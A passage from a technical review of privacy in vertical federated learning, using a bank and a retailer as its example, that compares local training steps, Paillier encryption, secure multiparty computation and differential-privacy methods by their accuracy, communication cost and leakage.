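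| Five local steps | 0.586 | 0.676 | 0.606 |
| Step-by-step, trainable combining layer | 0.586 | 0.791 | 0.605 |

Local steps had no effect on the two-class attack, which remained perfect, and hardly affected feature reconstruction. They did weaken the ten-class attacks. If the penalty did not reduce accuracy, the scores correspond to an average attack success rate of roughly 85 per cent with step-by-step training and 68 per cent with local steps. The trainable layer reduced it to about 37 per cent, so the design of the server's model mattered more than the local steps.

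Local steps helped mostly against the attack on batch totals. Zou and colleagues explain that gradients from a barely trained model reveal the most about labels, and that step-by-step training shares more of these early gradients. With five local steps, the model leaves this early stage after fewer exchanges, although the first gradients still come from an untrained model.

This test is weaker evidence about the number of messages than it seems. Zou and colleagues' settings specify 30 passes over the digits for both methods. If each batch had one exchange per pass, both methods sent the same number of messages, and the difference in results came from the extra training between exchanges. A company that used local steps to stop training earlier might see a larger benefit, but the benchmark did not measure this.

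The results were also less consistent when the parties used stronger defences. One such defence limits how much information the embeddings contain about labels and features. At one setting, its score against the two-class attack fell from 0.694 with step-by-step training to 0.612 with local steps, which means it protected less well. Against the ten-class attacks, the score of a defence that disguises the labels rose from 0.822 to 0.968. The data support Zou and colleagues' conclusion that FedBCD is less vulnerable overall when there is no defence, but a company cannot assume that local steps will strengthen the defence it uses.

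### Whether the messages are personal data

If the bank can recover a customer's purchases from an embedding, data protection law may treat the embedding as personal data. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for EU institutions, wrote the 2025 *TechDispatch* with the Spanish data protection agency. According to this report, exchanged model updates may not be anonymous, so the organisation responsible for the data has to assess in each case whether anyone could extract information about an individual in the training data from what the parties exchange. It should do so when designing the system, and add safeguards if reconstruction is possible.

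According to the report, this risk is lower than that of sharing the full dataset, and reconstructing the original data will probably be difficult and in most cases perhaps impossible. The report also states that it does not represent an EDPS policy position.

However, this assessment covers weights and gradients, the usual messages in horizontal learning, but not embeddings. A weight update typically combines many people's records, which the recipient has to separate to learn about any one person. In vertical learning, each embedding belongs to one customer, and the bank knows which one. A returned gradient may show whether that customer defaulted. Without further protection, such messages are hard to describe as anonymous, even if averaged updates are.

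British guidance covers repeated messages more directly. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024) advises organisations to consider both attackers who observe gradients or single updates and attackers who watch the model change over time. For the bank and the retailer, that means assessing everything they will exchange about a customer, including prediction requests after training, together with what each already knows about that person.

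## Encryption and secure computation: privacy paid for in time and bytes

Attacks that read labels from individual returned gradients fail if the retailer receives those gradients only in encrypted form. But the retailer still has to train its model, so it must calculate with numbers it cannot read. The Paillier scheme allows this for additions, but it takes a lot of computing time and makes messages much longer. Secure multiparty computation allows any calculation, but it needs servers that do not collude and a great many messages between them.

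### One training step on encrypted numbers

In the Paillier scheme, the key holder picks two large secret primes and publishes their product *n*. Anyone can then encrypt a whole number *m* by drawing a random number *r* and computing

$$E(m)=(1+n)^m\,r^n \bmod n^2,$$

the remainder after division by $n^2$. Only someone who knows the primes can decrypt it. Multiplying two ciphertexts (encrypted numbers) adds the exponents of 1 + *n*, so the product is an encryption of the sum. With the toy key *n* = 15, for example, 3 becomes 53 if *r* is 2, and 4 becomes 223 if *r* is 7. The product of 53 and 223 leaves a remainder of 119 after division by 225, and 119 decrypts to 7. Raising a ciphertext to the power *k* multiplies the hidden number by *k*. There is no way to multiply two hidden numbers together. The random *r* matters because labels take only two values, and without it every defaulter would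 have the same ciphertext.

Hardy, Henecka and colleagues (2017), in *Private federated learning on vertically partitioned data via entity resolution*, used this kind of encryption for logistic regression. A third party, the coordinator, has the secret key, while the two companies have only the public one. Since the logistic function is not a sum, Hardy and colleagues replace the loss with a quadratic approximation. With *y* = 1 for default and *y* = −1 for repayment, the factor that the retailer needs for customer *i* becomes

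$$\tfrac14 s_i-\tfrac12 y_i,$$

and each company can compute its own part of this.

For the two customers from the section on communication cost, the bank contributes 0.4 and −0.6 to the scores and the retailer contributes 0.6 to each. One step then runs as follows:

1. The bank computes ¼ × 0.4 − ½ = −0.4 for the customer who defaulted and ¼ × (−0.6) + ½ = 0.35 for the one who repaid. It encrypts both numbers and sends them to the retailer.
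2. The retailer adds a quarter of its own contribution, 0.15, to each. The ciphertexts now hide the complete factors, −0.25 and 0.5.
3. The retailer multiplies each factor by its feature, which is 2 for both customers, and averages the results to get its encrypted gradient, 0.25. The bank receives the encrypted factors and computes its own gradient, −1.0, in the same way.
4. The coordinator decrypts the two gradients and updates the weights. With a step size of 0.1, the retailer's weight falls from 0.3 to 0.275 and the bank's rises from 0.2 to 0.3.

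Without the approximation, the new weights would be 0.277 and 0.302.

Hardy and colleagues also hide which customers the companies share. The coordinator matches the rows and gives both companies an encrypted list with a 1 for every matched row and a 0 for every other row. The companies multiply their numbers by this list, so unmatched rows add an encrypted zero to the gradient.

The coordinator sees every gradient, and both companies see the weights at every step and can work out the average gradient from them. Hardy and colleagues do not treat these updates as private. The encryption therefore hides each customer's factor but not the batch average, which can reveal labels if the batch is small.

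In SplitNN, the retailer could in principle also use the returned gradients in encrypted form, because the chain rule multiplies them only by derivatives the retailer knows. It would then mask its encrypted result with random numbers, as in VAFL, and ask the bank to decrypt it. Encrypting the embeddings is harder, because the combining model applies nonlinear functions that Paillier does not support.

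### From four bytes to 512

A Paillier ciphertext is a remainder after division by $n^2$, where *n* is the public key's modulus, so it has up to twice as many bits as *n*. With a 2,048-bit key, it takes up 4,096 bits, or 512 bytes, however small the encrypted number is, so a four-byte number becomes 128 times larger. *Complex domain approach for reversible data hiding and homomorphic encryption* (2025) also gives 512 bytes for standard Paillier. *BatchCrypt* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) puts the growth at 64 times because it assumes that a ciphertext is about as long as the key. But in its test, 900,000 encrypted numbers took up 527 MB, or about 600 bytes each, including some extra information about scaling.

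In the example of the bank and the retailer, a batch has 128 embeddings of 128 numbers. The returned gradient for the batch therefore contains 16,384 numbers, which take up 65.5 kB unencrypted and 8.39 MB encrypted. Zhang and colleagues needed 1,153 seconds to encrypt their 900,000 numbers, or 1.28 milliseconds each. At that rate, encrypting the gradient for one batch would take 21 seconds. Longer keys are safer but increase the encryption time, which rose from 217 seconds with a 1,024-bit key to 3,111 seconds with a 3,072-bit key.

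A 2,048-bit key can encrypt a number of almost 2,048 bits, so encrypting one value at a time usually leaves most of the space in each ciphertext empty. The sender can instead round several numbers and pack them side by side into one long integer, just as 12 and 45 can share the number 00120045. Adding two such integers adds the numbers in each position, as long as each position has room for its sum. Multiplying by a known number multiplies every position by the same amount.

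A simple form of packing, which multiplies all entries in a ciphertext by the same number, is enough if the retailer's local model is a single layer, since each feature of a customer multiplies all 128 entries of that customer's returned gradient. If gradients and features have 16 bits each, the sums over a batch fit into 40 bits, and one ciphertext can hold 51 of them. Each customer's gradient then needs three ciphertexts instead of 128. In deeper local models, different entries have different multipliers, so this form of packing does not work.

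The table shows how long the returned gradients alone would take to encrypt and send in one pass over a million customers, assuming a 100-megabit-per-second connection and the encryption speed that Zhang and colleagues measured.

| | Data | Transfer | Encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unencrypted | 0.51 GB | 41 s | none |
| One number per ciphertext | 65.5 GB | 87 min | 46 h |
| Packed, single-layer local model | 1.54 GB | 2 min | 64 min |

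Even with packing, encrypting the gradients takes far longer than sending them. Parallel processing would reduce the encryption time but not the amount of data.

Zhang and colleagues tested packing in horizontal learning, where a server only adds up encrypted gradients. With nine participants in five data centres, encryption without packing made a training step 96 to 154 times longer. Participants spent about 80 per cent of their time encrypting and decrypting, and less than half a per cent computing gradients. Packing cut the data sent by a factor of 66 to 101 and made training 23 to 93 times faster. According to their contacts at WeBank, the overhead of encrypting gradients was too high for most of the bank's federated applications at the time, which were limited to cases with looser privacy requirements.

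*Efficient Batch Homomorphic Encryption for Vertically Federated XGBoost* (2021) applies packing to decision trees, where the passive party mainly needs sums. Its method first shifts all values so that none is negative, because negative numbers could spill over into neighbouring positions. *FLASHE* (2021) reports that messages remain much longer than unencrypted ones even after packing. It also notes that packing is incompatible with compression that sends only the largest entries, presumably because the participants select different entries and the positions no longer match.

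### Rounding and approximation

Paillier works only with whole numbers, so the parties have to scale and round their values before encrypting them. *Encryption-Compatible Clustered Federated Learning via Distributed Expectation-Maximization over Metadata* (2026) uses a scale of one billion. A factor of −0.2689414214 would become −268,941,421, with an error of less than half a billionth. The additions that follow are exact. At this precision, rounding could change a tree in SecureBoost only if two questions had nearly identical gains, so it is reasonable to call the method lossless, though not strictly true.

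Packing leaves fewer bits for each number. Zhang and colleagues cap very large gradients and round the rest up or down at random, so the rounding errors tend to cancel out. They report an accuracy loss of less than 1 per cent.

The approximation of the logistic function can cause larger errors. Suppose a customer who defaulted has a score of 4. The exact factor is −0.018, so training hardly changes the score. The approximate factor is ¼ × 4 − ½ = 0.5, which lowers the score although the prediction was already right. Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is rough for scores far from zero, but they found that putting the features on a common scale was enough for good results. Their model was as accurate as one trained on pooled data without encryption.

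CKKS, an encryption scheme for real numbers, adds a small numerical error of its own. In all of these cases the loss of accuracy can be small, but it depends on the precision and approximations the parties choose.

### Fewer encrypted exchanges

Encrypted messages take so much time and bandwidth that taking several local steps per exchange should save a lot of time. Liu and colleagues tested this with FedBCD in their 2019 experiment on encrypted credit-card data, mentioned earlier. One party had the labels and six months of payments and bills, and the other had customer profiles, including education and marital status. The table gives the times in minutes.

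| Target AUC | Local steps per exchange | Exchanges | Total local steps | Computing | Communication | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 17 | 17 | 11.3 | 11.3 | 22.7 |
| | 10 | 2 | 20 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 13.6 |
| 75% | 1 | 30 | 30 | 20.5 | 20.1 | 40.6 |
| | 10 | 4 | 40 | 23.7 | 2.9 | 26.7 |
| 80% | 1 | 46 | 46 | 32.2 | 30.7 | 62.9 |
| | 5 | 13 | 65 | 43.5 | 9.1 | 52.6 |
| | 10 | 7 | 70 | 41.5 | 5.1 | 46.7 |

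The number of exchanges needed to reach an AUC of 80 per cent fell by 85 per cent and communication time by 83 per cent, but total time fell by only 26 per cent. Computing, which had taken half of the original time, rose by 9.3 minutes because the parties took 70 local steps instead of 46 and each step on encrypted data took more than half a minute. This increase offset over a third of the 25.6 minutes saved on communication. Removing the last seven exchanges would have saved only another five minutes.

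The saving in total time was 40 per cent for the lowest target, 34 per cent for the middle one and 26 per cent for the highest. Stale information required more extra steps as the target rose, as it did in the unencrypted tests on advertising data, and encryption makes each step slow. The times are out of date, but local steps will save little whenever computing takes longer than communication.

### Three servers that cannot read the data

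In secure multiparty computation, a party can split each number into random shares and give them to different servers. To share the number 7, the retailer could draw 23 and 58 at random and choose 26 as the third share. The shares add up to 107, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 100. In the protocols of Jin and colleagues, each of three servers gets two of the three shares. One server's shares reveal nothing about the number, because the missing share could have any value. To add two shared numbers, each server adds its own shares. Multiplication requires messages between the servers, and operations such as comparison and division require more messages.

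Running a whole neural network this way would be very slow, so Jin and colleagues use secure computation only for the combining model. Each company runs its local model on its own data in the ordinary way and sends shares of the embeddings to the servers. The label holder also sends shares of the labels. The servers compute the gradients, limit the length of each customer's gradient, add noise and update the combining model without access to the underlying values. They reconstruct the combining model only after training.

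Two of the three protocols keep the pre-trained local models fixed, so the companies send their shares only once, as in single-exchange training, although the servers still exchange messages at every training step. One of these protocols secretly shuffles the customers before every pass, and the other uses noise correlated from step to step, which makes shuffling unnecessary. The third protocol also trains the local models. The servers return a noisy gradient for the whole batch, and each company estimates the gradients for individual customers by solving a system of linear equations.

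These protocols assume that all parties and servers are honest but curious and that at most one server is corrupt. If two servers collude, they can combine their shares and read everything. The bank and the retailer would therefore have to find server operators that each trusts not to help the other. Jin and colleagues argue that cheating would expose organisations to too much legal and reputational risk. They also say the servers could use components that withstand cheating, though such protocols are harder to design.

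Jin and colleagues tested the protocols on CIFAR-10 photographs split between two parties. Each party used a ResNet-18, a standard image model, pre-trained on ImageNet, to produce embeddings of 1,000 numbers. The combining model was a single layer. The table gives the cost of one batch of 128 images and the accuracy after 20 passes with a privacy budget of 8. The fast network had a bandwidth of 1 gigabit per second and a delay of 1 millisecond, and the slow one had 200 megabits per second and 20 milliseconds.

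| Protocol | Data per batch | Fast network | Slow network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed local models, shuffling | 474 MB | 14.9 s | 83.9 s | 73.7% |
| Fixed local models, correlated noise | 454 MB | 14.6 s | 82.6 s | 71.2% |
| Trained local models, correlated noise | 6,221 MB | 132.8 s | 686.6 s | 71.5% |

Unprotected embeddings for the same batch would take about 1 MB. A pass over 50,000 images contains 391 batches, so 20 passes on the slow network would take about a week with fixed local models and correlated noise. Training the local models as well would take two months and raise accuracy by 0.3 points. Cutting the embeddings to 512 numbers roughly halved both the time and the data for the protocols with fixed local models.

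These times leave out a preparatory phase in which the servers generate random numbers. Jin and colleagues say this phase takes significant time. But they ran the protocols on a single processor thread of a laptop, so better hardware should speed up the computing.

Ordinary training reached 90.0 per cent, but it used no noise and also updated the local models, so the gap of 16 to 19 points does not measure the effect of secure computation. In a second test, with local models pre-trained on CIFAR-100, ordinary training reached 91.4 per cent and the shuffling protocol 81.2 per cent with a privacy budget of 1. Raising the budget to 10 increased the protocol's accuracy to only 81.7 per cent, so most of the gap in that test probably comes from keeping the local models fixed or limiting the gradients rather than from the noise. Jin and colleagues appear to have measured accuracy in separate runs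 without secure computation, so the effect of the secure protocol's approximate division and square roots on accuracy is unknown.

They also could not measure how much time their design saves compared with training entirely under secure computation. They know of no work that has trained a ResNet-18 this way, and earlier attempts used simpler networks such as AlexNet. The saving is probably very large, because the combining layer has only about 20,000 weights, while each ResNet-18 has more than 11 million.

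### What the finished model reveals

A secure computation hides everything except its result, but the result can sometimes reveal a party's private input. If two lenders securely compute a customer's total debt, each can subtract its own figure and learn what the customer owes the other. Similarly, if the bank knows that a customer's score is 1.0 and that its own contribution was 0.4, it knows that the retailer contributed 0.6.

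Jin and colleagues distinguish input privacy from output privacy. A system has input privacy if no server learns anything from the intermediate values during training. It has output privacy if everything the servers release, including the finished model, satisfies differential privacy. Paillier encryption and secure multiparty computation can provide input privacy, but output privacy requires adding noise.

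A membership inference attack achieved an AUC of 0.68 against the model from ordinary training on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 0.5. It achieved at most 0.52 against the models trained with added noise at a privacy budget of 8. Encrypting the training without adding noise would have produced essentially the same model as ordinary training, so the attack would have worked just as well on it.

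The noise protects the people in the training data but not new loan applicants. If the retailer sends an applicant's embedding unencrypted, the bank can try to reconstruct the applicant's features. Preventing this would require secure computation for every prediction as well.

Encryption also does not stop a party from faking its input, as in the attack Yang and colleagues described. It would make the faking harder to notice, because the other parties cannot inspect what they receive. The size and timing of messages also remain visible, and Hardy and colleagues assume that both companies know the number and types of each other's features.

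Secure computation can, however, make output privacy much less damaging to accuracy. A party that has to protect its own embeddings must add noise to each customer's embedding before sending it. With secure computation, the servers can add up the gradients of a whole batch and add noise to the total. After 100 passes on CIFAR-10 with a privacy budget of 8, Jin and colleagues' shuffling protocol reached 72.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 24.0 per cent when the parties added noise to their own embeddings.

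## Differential privacy: how noise links privacy, accuracy and the number of exchanges

If the retailer adds random noise to its embeddings, the bank can no longer be sure what a customer bought, whatever else it knows. But noise tends to cancel out over many messages about the same customer. To stay within a fixed privacy budget, the retailer therefore has to add more noise to each message if it sends more of them, which tends to make the model's predictions less accurate.

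### The formal guarantee

Call two datasets neighbours if they differ in one person's record. A randomised procedure $\mathcal M$ satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for all neighbours *D* and *D′* and every set *E* of possible outputs,

$$P[\mathcal M(D)\in E]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[\mathcal M(D')\in E]+\delta.$$

Suppose an attacker thinks there is an even chance that a customer's record was in the data. With δ = 0 and ε = 1, no output can raise that chance above 73 per cent. The limit is 88 per cent for ε = 2 and 99.97 per cent for ε = 8, so ε = 8 gives little protection in the worst case. The term δ allows for rare failures. A company that published each complete record with probability 1 in 100,000 would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.00001, but would expose about ten of its customers if it had a million. δ should therefore be well below one divided by the number of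 people in the data.

To send a list of numbers *v* under this guarantee, a company first clips it, which means shortening it if its length exceeds a limit *C*:

$$\text{clip}(v)=v\cdot\min\left(1,\frac{C}{\|v\|}\right).$$

With *C* = 1, the list (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). The company then adds a random number to each entry, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation *s*. Let Δ be the furthest that one record can move the clipped result. Detecting the record is then at least as hard as telling apart two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 whose centres are μ = Δ/*s* apart. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, μ corresponds to

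$$\delta(\varepsilon)=\Phi\left(-\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu}+\frac{\mu}{2}\right)-e^{\varepsilon}\,\Phi\left(-\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu}-\frac{\mu}{2}\right).$$

At δ = 0.00001, μ = 1 gives an ε of about 4.4. Lowering ε to 1 requires a μ of about 0.27, which means adding nearly four times as much noise.

Composition rules give the total privacy loss from several messages. The simplest rule adds up their ε and δ. A better rule for normal noise gives *T* messages with the same μ a combined privacy parameter of $\sqrt T\,\mu$. To stay within a fixed total, the noise in each message must therefore grow as $\sqrt T$.

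Xie, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning by Efficient Communication with ADMM*, use Rényi differential privacy, an accounting method in which the costs of messages simply add up. They prove that *T* exchanges with noise of standard deviation σ*C* have a total budget of

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\alpha T}{2\sigma^2}+\log\left(1-\frac1\alpha\right)+\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\,\log\frac{1}{\alpha\delta}$$

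for any α above 1, so the parties can choose the α that gives the smallest ε. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, σ has to be about 4 for one exchange, 40 for a hundred and 400 for ten thousand.

### One person's record in several databases

In vertical learning, a customer's record consists of purchases at the retailer, income and debts at the bank, and a label. Neighbouring datasets might differ in the customer's entries at one company, the customer's entries at every company, or everything one company holds about all its customers. Xie and colleagues point out that "user-level" privacy can mean either of the last two. They protect everything one company holds and call this client-level privacy.

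A customer's complete record is less well protected than the part each company holds. If four companies each send messages with μ = 1 for their own columns, and their noise is independent, the complete record has μ = 2. At δ = 0.00001, ε is then more than 9, compared with about 4.4 for each company's part.

The guarantees also cover different messages. VIMADMM is Xie and colleagues' own method, and the other three have come up in earlier sections.

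| Method | Where the noise goes | What the budget covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIMADMM | Embeddings, before upload | Everything one passive party holds | Labels, and embeddings for later predictions |
| PBM-VFL | Embeddings, of which the server sees only the sum | One party's features, with a larger budget for the whole record | Labels |
| DPZV | The server's replies | Each record's influence on the replies | Uploaded embeddings |
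| FedOnce | The training of the models | The finished model | Embeddings sent to the label holder |

An ε of 1 in one row is therefore not comparable with an ε of 1 in another. For example, DPZV's guarantee would not protect a retailer's embeddings, and VIMADMM's would not protect a bank's list of defaulters.

### How the noise grows with the number of exchanges

DPZV sets its noise with the rule

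$$\sigma=\frac{2C\sqrt T}{D\mu},$$

where *T* is the number of training iterations and *D* the number of records. With *C* = 1, *D* = 10,000 and μ = 1, the noise is 0.002 for 100 iterations and 0.02 for 10,000.

In each reply, the server sends the average of one clipped number per customer, plus noise. Each number lies between −*C* and *C*, so one customer can change the average of a batch of *B* by at most 2*C*/*B*. The rule multiplies this by *B*/*D*, the chance that the customer is in the batch, and by $\sqrt T$ for composition, so the batch size cancels out.

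The factor *B*/*D* is doubtful. It assumes that the recipient of a reply does not know whether the customer was in the batch. According to *PBM-VFL*, this kind of saving does not carry over directly to vertical learning, because the parties know exactly which records they are using. With batches of 100 and 100 iterations, each of the 10,000 customers appears once on average. That customer can move the server's reply by 0.02, ten times the noise of 0.002, so the retailer might well notice. If the rule instead counted every exchange in which a customer takes part at its full cost, it would become

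$$\sigma=\frac{2C}{\mu}\sqrt{\frac{T}{BD}},$$

and the noise in the two examples would be 0.02 and 0.2. Both versions grow as $\sqrt T$, so the link to the number of exchanges remains, but DPZV's stated budgets may be too optimistic.

DPZV's convergence bound shows how the noise affects training. Leaving out constants and smaller terms, the error is of order $1/\sqrt T+\sigma^2/\sqrt T$. Under a fixed budget σ² grows in proportion to *T*, which turns the bound into

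$$\frac{a}{\sqrt T}+b\sqrt T.$$

This is smallest at *T* = *a*/*b*, and further training increases it. Since *b* is proportional to 1/μ², halving μ reduces the best number of iterations to a quarter.

However, more exchanges would do no harm if the server only averaged the scores it received. For the same privacy budget, the retailer can send a customer's score once with noise of 0.5 or a hundred times with noise of 5, and the average of the hundred scores also has noise of 0.5. But the server also applies nonlinear functions, and errors that pass through those do not average out, as with compressed scores. For a true score of 1.0, which corresponds to a default probability of 0.73, noise of 0.5 gives an average probability of 0.72 and noise of 5 gives about 0.57. Many very noisy embeddings can therefore be worse than a few moderately noisy ones.

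### Using a noisy message more than once

Local steps can reduce the number of exchanges without using more of the privacy budget. Under differential privacy's post-processing property, anyone can do further computation on a noisy message without additional privacy loss, as long as they do not use the protected data again. A retailer can therefore take 25 local steps using one noisy returned gradient, and only that one message counts against the budget. It can also use its own records in these steps without adding noise to them, because its local model stays in-house and its next embeddings get fresh noise.

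If training takes 10,000 steps, taking 25 local steps per exchange cuts the number of exchanges to 400. By DPZV's rule, the noise in each message then falls to a fifth, from 0.02 to 0.004. But each message's error is now repeated in 25 steps, so it adds up to 25 × 0.004 = 0.1. With 25 separate messages, the errors partly cancel, and the total is typically $\sqrt{25}$ × 0.02, which is also 0.1. So reusing messages doesn't reduce the total error if the gradient hardly changes and the noise simply adds to it. Reuse can still help when noisy embeddings pass through nonlinear functions, or when the parties make better use of each message than by repeating the same step.

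VIMADMM does the latter. The server keeps a separate set of weights for each party and adds up the parties' weighted embeddings to get a customer's scores. It also keeps a target for these scores, which is a compromise between the label and the current prediction, and a running correction for the difference between target and prediction. It subtracts the other parties' contributions from the target and sends the retailer the remainder, along with the correction and the retailer's set of weights. The retailer then trains its local model to produce the remainder.

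Suppose the target is 0.9, the bank contributes 0.4 and the retailer contributes 0.2, so the retailer's contribution should rise to 0.5. Without the correction, a step size of 0.1 closes a tenth of the remaining gap at each step, so the contribution reaches 0.46 after 20 steps. With FedBCD, the retailer would repeat its first step, an increase of 0.03, and reach 0.5 after 10 steps and 0.8 after 20.

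Xie and colleagues tested both methods on digits divided among 14 parties and on CIFAR photographs divided among nine. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| | Digits, no noise | ε = 8 | ε = 1 | CIFAR, no noise | ε = 8 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SplitNN | 96.9 | 56.5 | 16.8 | 68.3 | 21.1 | 15.8 |
| FedBCD | 96.6 | 66.1 | 65.1 | 71.2 | 70.7 | 55.4 |
| VIMADMM | 97.1 | 92.4 | 92.1 | 75.3 | 73.8 | 61.7 |

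FedBCD and SplitNN send the same kinds of message and differ mainly in how many times the parties use each message. At ε = 1, FedBCD was more accurate than SplitNN by 48 points on the digits and 40 points on the photographs, which is good evidence that reusing messages can help under a fixed privacy budget.

Most of VIMADMM's lead over SplitNN was present with one local step per exchange, especially on the digits. There it reached 90.6 per cent accuracy at ε = 1 with one step, and twenty steps added 1.5 points. On CIFAR, accuracy rose from 48.2 per cent with one step to 62.9 with thirty.

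A second experiment protected the labels instead. The server added noise to them once, before training, and everything after that was post-processing, so extra exchanges used no privacy budget. SplitNN then did almost as well as VIMADMM: at ε = 1.4 it reached 91.8 per cent on the digits, compared with 92.8 for VIMADMM, and 49.7 per cent on CIFAR, compared with 53.0. FedBCD did worse than SplitNN on both. The large differences in the first table therefore seem to depend on the noise in each exchange. However, local steps still raised VIMADMM's accuracy on CIFAR by ten points, although they saved no budget, so part of their benefit at ε = 1 probably comes from better training.

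The amount of noise in the first experiment also suggests a different explanation for VIMADMM's success. Each party clips the embeddings of a whole batch together, because the guarantee covers everything the party holds. A batch has 1,024 records with 60 numbers each, or 61,440 entries, and noise of σ*C* in every entry has a total length of about 248σ*C*. Even for a single exchange, ε = 1 requires a σ of about 4, so the noise is around a thousand times as long as the clipped embeddings. The server can hardly learn much from such a message, but the local models can still learn, because each party trains on its own clean features and the server's reply, which contains information about the labels.

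The server's update rules make the correction for each customer equal to the gradient of the loss at the target, so a passive party can read every label from the signs, as it can with ordinary gradients of the class scores. At ε = 1, the method therefore reaches 92 per cent accuracy with strong protection for the retailer's training data, but it does not protect the bank's list of defaulters unless the server also adds noise to the labels.

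Without noise, VIMADMM also needed far less communication to reach 65 per cent accuracy on CIFAR, sending 125 MB compared with 2,598 MB for FedBCD and 4,082 MB for SplitNN. Given the message sizes, these totals correspond to 44, 616 and 968 exchanges respectively. If adding noise did not change these counts, SplitNN would need 4.7 times as much noise per message as VIMADMM for the same privacy budget.

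### Adding noise by tossing coins

In PBM-VFL, the server learns only the sum of the parties' embeddings, so the parties' noise protects them jointly. The method combines secure aggregation with the Poisson binomial mechanism, which rounds a number and makes it noisy in one operation. A party with an entry *x* between −*C* and *C* tosses *b* biased coins, each of which lands heads with probability

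$$p=\frac12+\frac{\beta}{C}\,x,$$

and reports the number of heads. The setting β, at most a quarter, determines how strongly *x* affects the coins. With *C* = 1, β = 0.25 and *b* = 16, an entry of 0.6 gives a probability of 0.65 and an entry of −0.2 gives 0.45. Suppose that the two parties get 11 and 7 heads.

Before sending these counts, each pair of parties agrees on random masks that one adds and the other subtracts. The masks cancel in the total, so the server learns that there were 18 heads but not how many each party contributed. It subtracts the 16 heads expected if both entries were 0 and divides by β*b* = 4, which gives an estimate of 0.5, compared with a true sum of 0.4. The estimate is correct on average and has a standard deviation of about 0.7 in this example.

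This works less well for the bank and the retailer. If the bank runs the server and also contributes an embedding, it can subtract its own count from the total and see the retailer's. The masks then hide nothing from the bank, and only the retailer's own coin flips protect its embedding. The method is more useful when there are several passive parties and, as *PBM-VFL* assumes, none of the participants collude.

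For *T* exchanges with batches of *B* out of *N* records, *M* parties and embeddings of *P* numbers, the stated budget for one party's features is

$$\varepsilon(\alpha)=C_0\,\frac{TB}{N}\cdot\frac{P\,b\,\beta^2\alpha}{M},$$

where $C_0$ is a constant and α again comes from Rényi accounting. The convergence theorem says that, for a small enough step size η, the average squared gradient is at most

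$$\frac{2(\mathcal L_0-\mathcal L_T)}{\eta T}+2L\eta\,\frac{\sigma^2}{B}+(1+2L\eta)\,\frac{C^2MP\,\kappa}{4\beta^2 b}.$$

The first two terms are those of ordinary training, with $\mathcal L_0$ and $\mathcal L_T$ for the initial and final loss, *L* for the smoothness of the loss and σ² for the variation between batches. The last term comes from the coins, and κ limits how strongly the gradients react to errors in the embeddings. The parties and the server exchange about

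$$TBMP\,\big(\log_2(bM)+32\big)$$

bits, since the counts are short but the returned gradients have full length.

More coins make the estimate more precise and add little to the messages, but they use more of the budget. Solving the first formula for *b*β² and inserting it in the error bound shows what happens when the budget is fixed. The noise term becomes proportional to

$$\frac{TB}{N}\cdot\frac{P^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

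The fraction *TB*/*N* is the number of passes over the data, so doubling the passes doubles the error from noise. Halving the embedding length cuts this error to a quarter, if κ stays the same, and halves the amount of data sent. In this respect, a company that can manage with shorter embeddings improves both communication and privacy.

Adding more noise to each message can weaken the overall protection, because training takes longer. The table covers the tests on CIFAR-10 with four parties, where the target was 80 per cent accuracy on the training data. The last column is calculated from the budget formula and scaled so that the lowest total is 1.

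| Coins *b* | β | Passes | Data sent | Total budget used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.10 | 411 | 4,570 MB | 3.4 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 54 | 600 MB | 1.0 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 64 | 725 MB | 1.1 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 38 | 430 MB | 1.4 |
| 16 | 0.05 | 442 | 5,110 MB | 3.6 |
| 16 | 0.10 | 41 | 470 MB | 1.3 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 30 | 345 MB | 2.2 |

With 16 coins, lowering β from 0.10 to 0.05 cut the privacy budget used by each message to a quarter. But training took almost eleven times as many passes, so the total privacy budget rose to 2.7 times its previous level and the parties sent eleven times as much data. With β = 0.05 and only four or eight coins, the model never reached the target.

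*PBM-VFL* reports that training without noise took 21 passes and moved 4,300 MB, about ten times as much data as the private version. The 4,300 MB figure is probably a misprint. One private pass with 16 coins moved 11.5 MB, and full-length messages in both directions are less than twice as long, so 21 passes should need roughly 400 MB. The private version therefore saved little or no communication.

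With 16 coins, test accuracy was almost the same as without noise, and much better than when each party added normal noise to its own embeddings. However, the experiments specify *b* and β rather than ε. For the setting in the table that needs the least communication, with four coins and β = 0.15, ε can be estimated roughly. If an entry changes from −*C* to *C*, the expected number of heads rises by 1.2, while the total from four parties has a standard deviation of about 2, so μ is 0.6 for one entry. For 16 entries and 54 passes, μ is 0.6 × 4 × 7.3, or about 18, which corresponds to an ε of more than 200. This is the worst case, in which every entry changes as much as possible, but differential privacy is a worst-case guarantee, and by that standard the successful runs on CIFAR-10 offered hardly any protection.

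*PBM-VFL* defines feature privacy as protecting all of a party's columns for every customer, but its privacy budget seems to fit one customer's features at one party better than the party's entire database. The proof treats the customers in a batch as separate and counts the privacy loss for only one of them. That normally requires neighbouring datasets to differ in only one customer, whereas replacing a party's whole database changes every customer's data.

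Protecting a customer's complete record requires a larger privacy budget than protecting only the part held by one party. With two parties, both contributions can change, which can move the sum twice as far, and the theorem for this case gives slightly more than four times the single-party budget. The same mechanism also protects each customer less than in horizontal learning, because the server receives a separate noisy sum for every customer.

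### Loss differences in place of gradients

Zeroth-order training replaces the returned gradient with the answer to a simpler question, namely whether a random change to the weights made the loss better or worse. The retailer picks a random direction *u* and computes two sets of embeddings, one with weights θ + λ*u* and one with θ − λ*u*, where λ is a small number. The server computes the loss ℓ for both and returns

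$$g=\frac{\ell(\theta+\lambda u)-\ell(\theta-\lambda u)}{2\lambda}.$$

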